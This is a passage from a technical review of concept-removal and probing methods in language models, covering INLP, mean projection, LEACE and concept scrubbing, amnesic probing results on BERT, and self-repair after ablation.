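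Stopping the removal early is also unsafe. In the artificial task with κ = 0.8, when accuracy first fell, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The classifier initially ignored length, so the removal created the dependence it was meant to eliminate.

Correlation also makes it harder to check whether a removal worked. If negation and contradiction match in 80% of examples, a probe can predict negation with 80% accuracy after a perfect removal by reading contradiction. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, a score of 80% doesn't prove that the removal was perfect, because traces of negation could produce the same score. The validation probe therefore needs training data in which the two properties are independent.

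### Does the problem apply to frozen language models?

Canby and colleagues doubted that this evidence applies to experiments on language models. They argued that it came from settings where researchers could train a model further after the removal, whereas a removal experiment tests what an existing model already does. They also noted that it covered only linear removal, not counterfactual or nonlinear edits.

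Kumar and colleagues kept everything frozen during removal in their main experiment, so the objection about further training doesn't apply to it. They retrained the classifier after each projection only in a variant, where the damage was milder, with accuracy falling by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8. However, they had fine-tuned RoBERTa for one narrow task beforehand, so their results are not about a general language model predicting words.

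Later mathematical work suggests that the choice of edit matters more when the model is frozen. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, compare projections that remove the same directions but treat the rest of the vector differently. All these projections lead to identical predictions if researchers retrain a linear classifier afterwards without penalizing large weights, but usually not if the classifier stays frozen. Their method, SPLICE, picks a projection that removes everything a linear probe could use while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label, so it protects only information that the researcher has labeled.

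Removing one feature while preserving another also stretches some vectors if the two features' directions overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two directions of length 1 whose dot product is ρ. Any linear edit that keeps one intact and removes the other must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is about 1.15 for ρ = 0.5, 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 no such edit exists. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, still calls damage to correlated concepts a central difficulty of removal, and tries to limit it by keeping edits close to the region that natural vectors occupy.

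Canby and colleagues' point about linear removal is better supported. Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that every other probe-based method will fail similarly. They also found that adversarial training failed, but that method changes the model itself, so its failure is weak evidence about editing a frozen model.

In their own experiments, Canby and colleagues trained validation probes on sentences in which the subject's number was independent of that of the noun just before the verb. They deliberately kept the natural correlation in the training data for the probes that guided the edits, but it was weak. In the test sentences with a noun just before the verb, that noun was singular after about 86% of singular subjects and 71% of plural ones. Results on this data can't show what happens at correlations as strong as those that ruined Kumar and colleagues' classifiers.

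The MultiNLI result at κ = 0.5 suggests that balancing the data for the editing probe as well would partly solve the problem. This is easy for subject number, but for a property like truthfulness, a researcher would first have to know what it is correlated with.

### Predicting the vectors from the properties

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, approach correlated features by reversing the usual direction of a probe. Their encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the model's vector from a list of properties. They measure the share of the variation in the vectors that the regression does not explain, then refit the regression without one group of properties and measure how much this share grows.

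A conventional probe may be able to read grammatical category from a model only because the vectors identify the word. In that case, leaving grammatical category out of the regression should make no difference, because word identity is already included. If the unexplained share grows, the vectors contain something about grammar that word identity doesn't supply.

In BERT, the unexplained share grew when Shen and colleagues left out grammatical features, and grew more when they left out word vectors. The same was true of wav2vec2, a speech model. So the syntax that probes find in these models isn't entirely a by-product of word identity.

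A conventional probe's accuracy does not reliably show how much of the variation in the vectors a property accounts for. A probe on the basic version of wav2vec2 could identify speakers with 94.5% accuracy at its best layer, and speech sounds with 70.3%. Yet leaving out the speaker's identity worsened the encoding probe's predictions less than leaving out the sounds. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers at well above the baseline, but the sounds accounted for almost none of the variation there.

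Comparisons between properties need care, because a property described with more numbers can explain more. When Shen and colleagues compressed their 100-number word vectors to 25 numbers, the measured contribution of words to wav2vec2's vectors fell to about 57% of its original value. The method also controls only for the properties on the list.

An encoding probe does not edit anything, and Shen and colleagues say it can't establish what role a property plays in the model's computation. By the margin rule, a property that accounts for very little of the variation can still determine the answer if the output responds strongly to its direction.

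## Parts of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT

Elazar and colleagues give the best-known example of a property that a probe can read but a model seems not to need. In a method they called amnesic probing, they took six grammatical properties that linear probes could read from the last layer of BERT-base, removed them one at a time, and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT got far fewer words right when they removed information about parts of speech, but slightly more right when they removed information about where phrases begin.

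Two of the properties are part-of-speech tags, one from a coarse set of 12, such as noun and verb, and the other from a fine-grained set of 45. The dependency label, with 41 values, gives a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. The named-entity label has 19 values. The last two properties are whether a phrase starts at a word and whether one ends there, so each has two values.

### How iterative nullspace projection works

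To remove a property, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to take gender out of word vectors. A linear probe for a property with 12 labels has 12 lists of weights, one per label. Together they form a table W, and multiplying W by a vector h gives the 12 scores. The nullspace of W is the set of vectors for which all these scores are zero. INLP works in rounds:

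1. Train a linear probe on the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the probe's nullspace, which means subtracting whatever part of the vector lies along any of the probe's weight lists. The probe now gives every vector the same scores.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe comes within one percentage point of the majority rate.

The result is a single matrix P that removes the directions of all the probes at once, so the edited vector is h′ = Ph.

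A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose two singular words have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 4), and two plural words have (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). Elazar and colleagues used support vector machines, whose boundary depends on the examples nearest to it. Here those are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the probe uses only the first entry. Projection sets that entry to zero, which leaves (0, 0) and (0, 4) for singular and (0, 0) and (0, −4) for plural. A new probe can still classify three of the four words correctly from the second entry. The second round sets that entry to zero too, which also removes any other information the vectors might have contained.

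INLP blocks only linear probes. When Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word vectors, 35 rounds cut a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small MLP still got 85.0%. In a 2021 talk, Elazar and colleagues considered linear removal suitable for the last layer because it is "only multiplied by a matrix" afterwards. Matrix multiplication can't use information that no linear probe can read. But BERT's full prediction head also contains the nonlinear GELU step, so an edit made before the head could leave information that the head can use.

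INLP can fail to remove even a linear signal completely. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used it on five models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, to remove a signal for whether an answer was correct. After 32 rounds, probes still scored between 0.58 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. RLACE, a method that learns a projection to remove as much of the signal as possible, lowered the scores to about 0.5 on all five models.

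### The random control and the label-restoration test

Elazar and colleagues compared removing each property with removing the same number of random directions. They only concluded that BERT used a property if removing it hurt predictions more than removing the random directions did.

A second test checked whether the removal also destroyed other information. The researchers attached 32 extra numbers to each edited vector to encode the word's true label, so all nouns got one list of numbers and all verbs got another. They then retrained the output step and the extra numbers, keeping the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage; otherwise, the edit must have removed something else.

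The retraining makes the test lenient. When Elazar and colleagues attached the labels to unedited vectors and retrained, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above BERT's original score, so an edited model that only returns to the original score has not fully recovered. The retrained output step can also learn to use traces of the removed feature that the original did not use. A stricter test would also retrain the output step on the edited vectors without the labels, to show how much of the recovery comes from retraining alone.

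### Results when BERT can see the word

In the main experiment BERT saw the complete sentence, including the word it had to predict. Before any edit, it was right 94.12% of the time on the text used for dependency labels and parts of speech, and 94.00% on the text used for the other three properties. All figures below except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Directions removed | Majority rate | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random control | After restoring labels |
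|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.44 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 13.22 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.76 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named-entity label | 133 | 86.09 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 59.25 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 58.51 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

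The evidence that BERT uses coarse part of speech looks strong. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the random control, and restoring the labels brought accuracy above its original level. The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker, even though removing them caused the largest drop. The random control caused almost the same drop, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.78%, so the removal had evidently destroyed other information too.

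Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. Probes read them with accuracy about 25 points above the majority rate, but removing them raised BERT's prediction accuracy by 0.21 points for phrase starts and 0.32 for phrase ends. The probabilities of other words hardly changed. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at this point in the network, and suggested that it may have processed them in earlier layers.

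The task may explain part of this. If the input includes the word, BERT can do well mostly by copying it, which doesn't require information about where phrases start. So the result provides little evidence about whether phrase boundaries help BERT predict a missing word from its context.

Elazar and colleagues also compared probe accuracy with the effect of removal across the six properties and found almost no rank correlation (about 0.09 in absolute value). They took this as a reason not to infer what a model uses from a probe's accuracy. The phrase-boundary results support that advice, but the correlation adds little support. With only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The low correlation also depends on ranking the probes by raw accuracy, which puts the named-entity probe first although it beats the majority rate by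 only 7 points. Ranking the probes by how far they beat the majority rate gives a correlation of 0.77 with the damage from removal.

The loss of accuracy follows the number of directions removed even more closely, and ranking the six properties by either one gives the same order. INLP removes up to one direction per label in each round, so properties with many labels tend to lose more directions. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which property matters most to BERT, because the amount removed differs so much between properties.

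### Results when the word is hidden

Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training. Before any edit, accuracy was 56.98% on the first text and 57.71% on the second.

| Property | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random control | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 4.67% | 4.67% | 20.46% |
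| Fine-grained part of speech | 675 | 6.01% | 24.69% | 59.51% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 33.28% | 54.55% | 66.49% |
| Named-entity label | 95 | 48.39% | 56.88% | 60.35% |
| Phrase start | 35 | 56.89% | 57.46% | 60.97% |
| Phrase end | 52 | 56.19% | 57.27% | 60.80% |

With the word hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's performance by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for the controls. So the well-known null result holds only when the word is visible in BERT's input. The effect when it is hidden is small, but in the direction expected if BERT made some use of phrase boundaries.

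The masked experiment can't show anything about dependency labels. The number of directions removed, 820, is larger than the 768 numbers in the vector because it is the number of rounds times the number of labels, and many of the directions overlap. The real removal and the random control both ended at 4.67%, which suggests that both had emptied the vector, so the output step would predict the same word every time.

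The label-restoration test is also harder to interpret here. Restoring the coarse part of speech raised accuracy to 66.49%, almost 10 points above the unedited model. BERT has to infer a hidden word's part of speech, and a probe could read it from the vector only 84.40% of the time. The true label therefore gives the output step information that BERT didn't have, so a recovery in accuracy could hide damage that the edit did to other information.

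### Which words suffer

The average loss for coarse part of speech conceals large differences between kinds of words. With the word hidden, BERT's accuracy on selected classes was:

| Class of the hidden word | Before removal | After random control | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01% | 72.94% | 4.28% |
| Particle | 96.40% | 95.71% | 18.74% |
| Determiner | 82.29% | 83.53% | 16.64% |
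| Verb | 46.72% | 44.85% | 34.99% |
| Noun | 42.91% | 38.94% | 34.26% |
| Numeral | 40.32% | 40.19% | 33.41% |

A missing word's part of speech helps BERT predict it much more when the word belongs to a small class, such as determiners or conjunctions. English has few determiners, such as "the" and "a", but many thousands of nouns, so BERT still has to use the meaning of the sentence to find the right noun.

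The errors fit this explanation. In the sentences Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate", "of" with "say" and "a" with "final". They also ran a tagger over BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, and it labelled 200 of them as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 after. General damage would make predictions worse, but it wouldn't obviously make BERT put verbs where conjunctions belong. These errors are therefore better evidence than the average drop that BERT uses part of speech.

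They then made a narrower edit, removing only the distinction between one class and all others, with 60 rounds for each class. Even within this one property, some distinctions mattered far more to the predictions than others. Removing the distinction between determiners and other words lowered overall accuracy by 5.94 points. Doing the same for nouns lowered it by 1.19 points, not much more than the random controls, which lowered it by up to 0.92.

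### Removing a property from earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues next removed properties from one layer at a time and ran the remaining layers as usual. Probes on later layers could often read the property again. When the word was unmasked, removing coarse part of speech in one of the first seven layers made later probes for it only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than on the unedited model. The edited vector probably still identified the word, which would let later layers work out its part of speech again. Removal in the upper layers caused larger losses, of 16.6 to 46.4 points.

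When the word was hidden, removal lasted only if it was done in the early layers. After an edit at layer 2, no part-of-speech probe at a later layer scored above 42.1%.

Removing a property did not always do the most harm at the layer where a probe could read it most easily. With the word visible, a probe could read coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but the effect of removing it on predictions peaked at layer 11, at 41.0 points. With the word hidden, the probe could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12. For phrase boundaries in hidden words, the effect of removal was largest in layers 5 to 7, although it was never big. This gives some support to the idea that BERT has mostly finished using phrase boundaries by the last layer.

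In 2019, Tenney and colleagues argued that BERT handles parts of speech in early layers and named entities in later ones, based on where each property was easiest to extract. Elazar and colleagues' results agree about named entities when the word is visible, but they found that removing part of speech had the greatest effect near the last layer. The comparison is not exact, because Tenney and colleagues studied the larger version of BERT.

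*LEACE* (2023) tests whether this depends on INLP. The paper introduces a removal method of the same name, which blocks all linear probes while changing the vectors as little as possible, and repeats the single-layer test with the word visible and a set of 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and a probe still beat the majority rate, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. LEACE's effect on BERT was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, whereas INLP did the most harm at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues also found a peak at layer 11 after subtracting the effect of the random control, so INLP's harm at layer 6 may be mostly general damage.

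### Mean projection and the 2025 rerun

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed mean projection, a simpler alternative to INLP, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. For a property with two values, it averages the vectors for each value and removes the direction that joins the two averages, without training a probe. In the four-word example, the averages are (1, 2) for singular and (−1, −2) for plural. Removing the direction between them turns the singular vectors into (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.8, 0.4), and the plural vectors into the same two points. Singular and plural can no longer be told apart, but the vectors still vary along one direction, whereas INLP had reduced them all to zero.

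Matching the class averages prevents linear probes from detecting a feature, but nonlinear probes can still detect it. After mean projection, an MLP still recovered gender from word vectors with 81.6% accuracy. A few extreme vectors can also pull a class's average away from where most of its vectors lie.

On the same word vectors, a single mean projection reduced the accuracy of a linear probe for two genders to about 50%, which took INLP 14 rounds. Mean projection also changed other relationships between words less. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words and found that mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, while INLP changed 43. INLP also made the vectors agree better with human judgements of similarity, but this may not have come from removing gender, because adding 34 random projections after the mean projection produced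 nearly the same improvement. Once a linear probe can no longer find the property, further rounds of INLP apparently do little more than random projections would.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran amnesic probing on BERT with all three methods. To apply mean projection to more than two labels, they took the average for each label minus the average of all other words, which gives one direction per label. With the word visible, BERT's accuracy was again 94.12% before any edit, and the results were:

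| Property | Method | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random control | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% | 87.06% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% | 96.75% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% | 96.58% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% | 92.23% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% | 96.81% |
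| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% | 96.83% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% | 96.56% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% | 96.80% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% | 96.79% |

In the INLP tests of dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech, removing random directions hurt BERT more than removing the targeted ones, so by the random control there was no evidence that BERT used either feature. Fine-grained part of speech had easily passed the same test in 2021. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to chance in training the probes, which led INLP to run for more rounds and remove 765 directions instead of 585.

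The random control also removed more dimensions than the INLP removal it was meant to match. Each random direction almost always removes a new dimension until none are left, so removing 779 of them erases all 768 dimensions of the vector, and removing 765 leaves only three. INLP's directions overlap, so after INLP the test vectors still varied along 110 dimensions for dependency labels and 122 for fine-grained part of speech. When INLP removes this many directions, failing the random control is therefore weak evidence about whether BERT uses the property.

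Mean projection and LEACE avoid the problem because they remove so little. Their random controls lowered accuracy by at most 0.41 points, while removing the property lowered it by 3.9 to 28.7 points. All three properties passed the test with both methods, and restoring the labels brought accuracy close to the same level each time. The results were similar when the word was hidden. Mean projection lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 44.61% for dependency labels, 34.20% for fine-grained part of speech and 48.56% for coarse part of speech, while accuracy with its random controls stayed above 56.6%.

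The rerun makes it more certain that BERT uses these properties, but it also shows that the first experiment overestimated how much BERT relies on them. Removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32.2 points in 2021. In the rerun, the drop was 21.2 points with INLP, 7.3 with mean projection and 3.9 with LEACE. After the edits, a linear validation probe for coarse part of speech scored 33.91% with INLP, 24.06% with mean projection and 25.87% with LEACE, compared with a majority rate of 31.76%. The smaller drops therefore can't be explained by less thorough removal, at least of what linear probes can read. Removing the dependency label had the largest effect with INLP, but with mean projection, removing fine-grained part of speech had about twice the effect of removing the dependency label.

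The breakdown by word class again showed the largest losses for determiners and conjunctions, and mean projection didn't affect verbs. However, the percentages seem to come from a very small sample. For example, the 88.24% for determiners before the edit is what 15 right answers out of 17 would give. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also based their main results on a single run, though they report that repeated runs of some experiments gave similar results.

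### Does the result for phrase boundaries hold?

The rerun covered only dependency labels and the two sets of part-of-speech tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the original data for named entities and phrase boundaries. They also expected little from repeating those tests, since INLP had not given clear results there and the other methods were unlikely to do worse. This is reasonable for comparing removal methods, but it leaves the best-known null result without a retest, and better methods would be most useful where INLP showed no effect.

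An experiment on a different task gives a reason to doubt such null results. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) used inference problems in which two sentences differ by one noun phrase. "She ate an apple" entails "She ate a fruit", but "She didn't eat a fruit" entails "She didn't eat an apple". The correct answer depends only on the direction of entailment in the context and the relation between the two noun phrases, so a model that solves these problems should need both.

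One version of RoBERTa got 79.79% of them right. When Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to remove either property from the vector that enters the model's classification head, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Removing both raised it by 0.32 points. Removing the correct answer cut a probe's accuracy at reading the answer from 78.05% to 40.56%, but lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.57 points. In a second version of RoBERTa, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.53 points, but removing either property again had almost no effect.

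The reasoning behind amnesic probing implies that the first model hardly uses the answer in its vectors to produce its output. Rozanova and colleagues conclude instead that INLP removed too little. INLP removes few directions for properties with two or three labels, and the vectors may contain the same information many times over. They note that phrase boundaries in BERT are the closest parallel in the original study, because they also have only two labels.

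Their explanation doesn't quite fit their description of the model, though. They treat the classification head as linear, but a linear head that still gets 78% right is a linear probe that can read the answer. Either INLP's probes missed information that a better linear probe would have found, or the head isn't linear. The second is plausible, because RoBERTa's standard classification head has a nonlinear hidden layer. A nonlinear head could use information that INLP was never meant to remove, and the same could happen in BERT if the edit comes before the GELU step.

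Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse edit, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that the probes found and removes everything else. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the relation between the noun phrases, or for both properties together, and faster than with random directions. For the direction of entailment alone, the rise was not clearly faster than with random directions. So at least one property whose removal had changed nothing did help the model when little else was left.

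They also found that removing a few random directions never made much difference, so for a property with two labels, doing no worse than the random control is a very easy standard to meet. When they kept only a few random directions instead, accuracy varied widely from one draw to the next. They therefore advise against relying on a single random baseline, which is what the original study used. This matters most for phrase boundaries in hidden words, where removal lowered accuracy by only 0.6 and 1.1 points more than the random control did.

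## Part of speech removed from every layer

When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT, probes could often read it again a few layers later. So a small drop in accuracy after such an edit may only mean that the model rebuilt the property. One remedy is to remove the property from every layer, but INLP removes so many directions that applying it at every layer would turn the output into gibberish. *LEACE* introduces an edit small enough to use at every layer and applies it to seven language models.

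### When a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess

The method relies on a theorem about averages. If every class of words has the same average vector, so that the average noun vector equals the average verb vector, then no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vector and always gives the same scores. The converse also holds. The loss can be any convex penalty for wrong predictions, including cross-entropy, which probes are often trained to minimise.

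The first half of the proof shows that if all classes share one average vector, a linear classifier with a convex loss can't beat a constant guess. The classifier's average score for nouns equals its score for the average noun vector. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. The classes share an average vector, so they also share an average score, and guessing that score every time gives a loss no higher than the classifier's.

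The average vector is the same for every label exactly when each entry of the vector has zero covariance with each label. An edit blocks linear probes if it removes the directions in which vectors and labels covary.

### The smallest edit that meets the condition

Many edits meet the condition, including mean projection. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new vectors. If h is a vector and μ the average of all vectors, the edited vector is

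h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

The whitening matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Q keeps only the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from h removes the linear information that h carries about the property.

The four-word example used for INLP shows how LEACE differs from earlier methods. The singular vectors were (1, 0) and (1, 4), and the plural ones (−1, 0) and (−1, −4), so the class averages are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Mean projection and LEACE both move each vector parallel to the line that joins the averages. Mean projection removes the vector's whole component in that direction, including variation unrelated to number. LEACE moves the vector only as far as needed to remove the information about number. The first entry alone shows whether a word is singular or plural, so LEACE subtracts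 (1, 2) from both singular vectors and adds it to both plural ones. Each class ends up with the vectors (0, −2) and (0, 2). The average squared distance moved is 5, compared with 8.2 for mean projection and 9 for INLP.

The formula gives the smallest edit no matter how one weights the directions when measuring distance. But a small edit can still do harm if the model's output is very sensitive to the directions that the edit changes.

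### What nonlinear layers can still read

LEACE doesn't guarantee anything about nonlinear probes. Suppose that along some direction the two singular vectors have the values −1 and 1, and both plural vectors have the value 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE doesn't change the vectors. A small neural network can still compute g(h) + g(−h), where h is the value and g sets negative numbers to zero. The result is 1 for both singular vectors and 0 for both plural ones. A feed-forward step inside the language model can do a similar calculation, and then even a linear probe can tell singular from plural again.

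The same example shows that the theorem limits a linear classifier's loss but not its accuracy. A classifier that predicts "singular" only for values above 0.5 gets three of the four vectors right.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that nonlinear probes can still recover a property after any of the linear methods, including LEACE. They train an encoder to compress a vector into a code statistically independent of the property, and a decoder to rebuild the vector from the code and the property's value. They prove that this removes all of the property and nothing else if the independence and the reconstruction are both perfect, which training doesn't guarantee. After this erasure on BERT vectors of short biographies, probes for gender were about 56% accurate, roughly chance, while a classifier still identified the person's profession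 about 74% of the time.

This doesn't directly solve the problem for removal experiments. The rest of a language model can't use the code, and turning it back into an ordinary vector requires choosing a value for the property, which makes the edit counterfactual rather than a removal. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated.

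### Concept scrubbing

To remove a property from a whole model, *LEACE* uses a procedure called concept scrubbing:

1. Run a large sample of labelled text up to the input of the first layer.
2. Fit the LEACE edit to those vectors and apply it.
3. Run the edited vectors through the layer.
4. Fit a new edit to the vectors that come out, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The procedure fits each edit to vectors that the earlier edits have already changed, so the edits still match the vectors at later layers.

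The experiment used four Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI and three LLaMA models from Meta, all of which predict the next token. An automatic tagger supplied the parts of speech. The experiment used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the edits and another 4.2 million to measure the loss. The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

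| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random control | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Word-frequency baseline | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

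At each layer, the random control removed the same number of dimensions as the part-of-speech edit, using a new random set for each batch of text. The word-frequency baseline ignores context and gives each token a probability based on how common it is.

SAL (Spectral Attribute Removal) is an older method that, in the form tested here, also equalises the class averages. For a property with two values, it amounts to mean projection. SAL does not adjust for correlations between features, and it removes part of the average vector that all words share, which LEACE keeps.

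Random edits barely changed the loss, except in the smallest model. LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 to 1.34 bits in the LLaMA models and by 1.55 to 2.93 bits in the Pythia models. The paper presents these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information that linear probes can read.

SAL raised the loss between 1.2 and 2.5 times as much as LEACE. Since both methods block linear probes, the paper attributes the difference to damage SAL does to other features. It points out that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

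LEACE's own figures may be too high for the same reason. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than the word-frequency baseline. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use the topic of the text, so it should beat a baseline that ignores context. The edits probably disrupted something else, perhaps by producing vectors the model had never learned to process. The random control can't rule this out, because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not how far the edit moves the vectors.

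The LLaMA results are easier to believe because these models stayed well below the baseline's loss. Removing part of speech reduced their advantage over the baseline by 47% to 59%. But the edit still affects more than grammar. After LEACE, every linear readout of the vector has the same average for nouns as for verbs, including any readout that encodes whether a word names a physical object.

### How later parts of a model compensate

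After an edit at a single layer, attention can help restore part of speech from other words, since a word that follows "the" is unlikely to be a verb. Feed-forward steps can also turn nonlinear traces back into linear ones, as in the example above. Scrubbing removes part of speech again when it reappears in linear form at the next layer's input. It can't stop a layer from using nonlinear traces, so it too can understate how much the model uses part of speech.

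*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a single direction found at layer 40 of a model and removed it at all 80 layers, because later layers might otherwise restore it. Responses classed as derailing fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Unlike scrubbing, this method removed the same direction at every layer.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation more directly by disabling layers of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then compared the change in the top answer's score with the layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that score.

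When a middle layer was disabled, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear relationship between direct effect and compensation accounted for 92% of the variance. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and some from late feed-forward layers that lowered the top answer's score less than they normally do. Because the compensation was incomplete, disabling a layer still had an effect, but a much smaller one than the layer's direct effect would suggest.

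*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found the same phenomenon, called self-repair, when single attention heads were disabled on general text. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model made up for almost none of the loss, and sometimes it overcompensated and the prediction improved. Rescaling by the final LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though the paper gives this figure only as a rough indication. A few neurons often did much of the remaining repair, but the neurons differed between prompts.

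Whether self-repair hides a component's importance depends on how the repair works. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the score of "opens", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Disabling the head also stops the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. That drop is the head's net contribution, although it looks as if the model repaired 70% of the damage. If instead a spare head starts working only when the first one is disabled, the small drop hides how much the model normally relies on the first head.

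There is evidence for both. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small on a task where it must end a sentence with the right person's name. After the researchers disabled the three main heads that copy the name, two heads that normally suppress copied words accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads that had not been strongly opposing the answer also began to contribute to it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that when a model self-repairs after an edit, the edit has mainly released opposition that already existed. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on whether the model judged a statement true or false. They then set the signal in those neurons to different strengths between its normal value and its value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 later directions they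 tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on only after a loss should not respond until the signal is weak enough. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

Of the 68 directions, 52 opposed the neurons' signal and 16 passed it on. This ratio may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose directions associated with words such as "true" and "false". Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the earlier 30%, but the edits differ. They swapped a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the vector, whereas removing a head's output usually does.

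Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, even in unedited models, each layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels the previous layer's. This held in five of seven model families. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer cancelled less, and in some cases added a vector in the same direction as the missing one. This effect was strongest in early layers. It suggests that models can restore some of the content of a vector as well as the final score, though Patrawala and colleagues caution that such a large edit puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

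These experiments all changed particular components, while removing a property changes the vectors that many components read. The 70% figure therefore can't be used to correct the results of removal experiments. But it does show that a small effect after an edit at one layer is weak evidence that the model didn't use what the edit changed.

### Scrubbing syntax from translation and parsing models

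*LEACE* called for tests on narrower properties than part of speech. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) ran such tests in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained small transformers from scratch, each with three encoder and three decoder layers. Some models translated English into Japanese, and others converted sentences into logical formulas, a task called semantic parsing.

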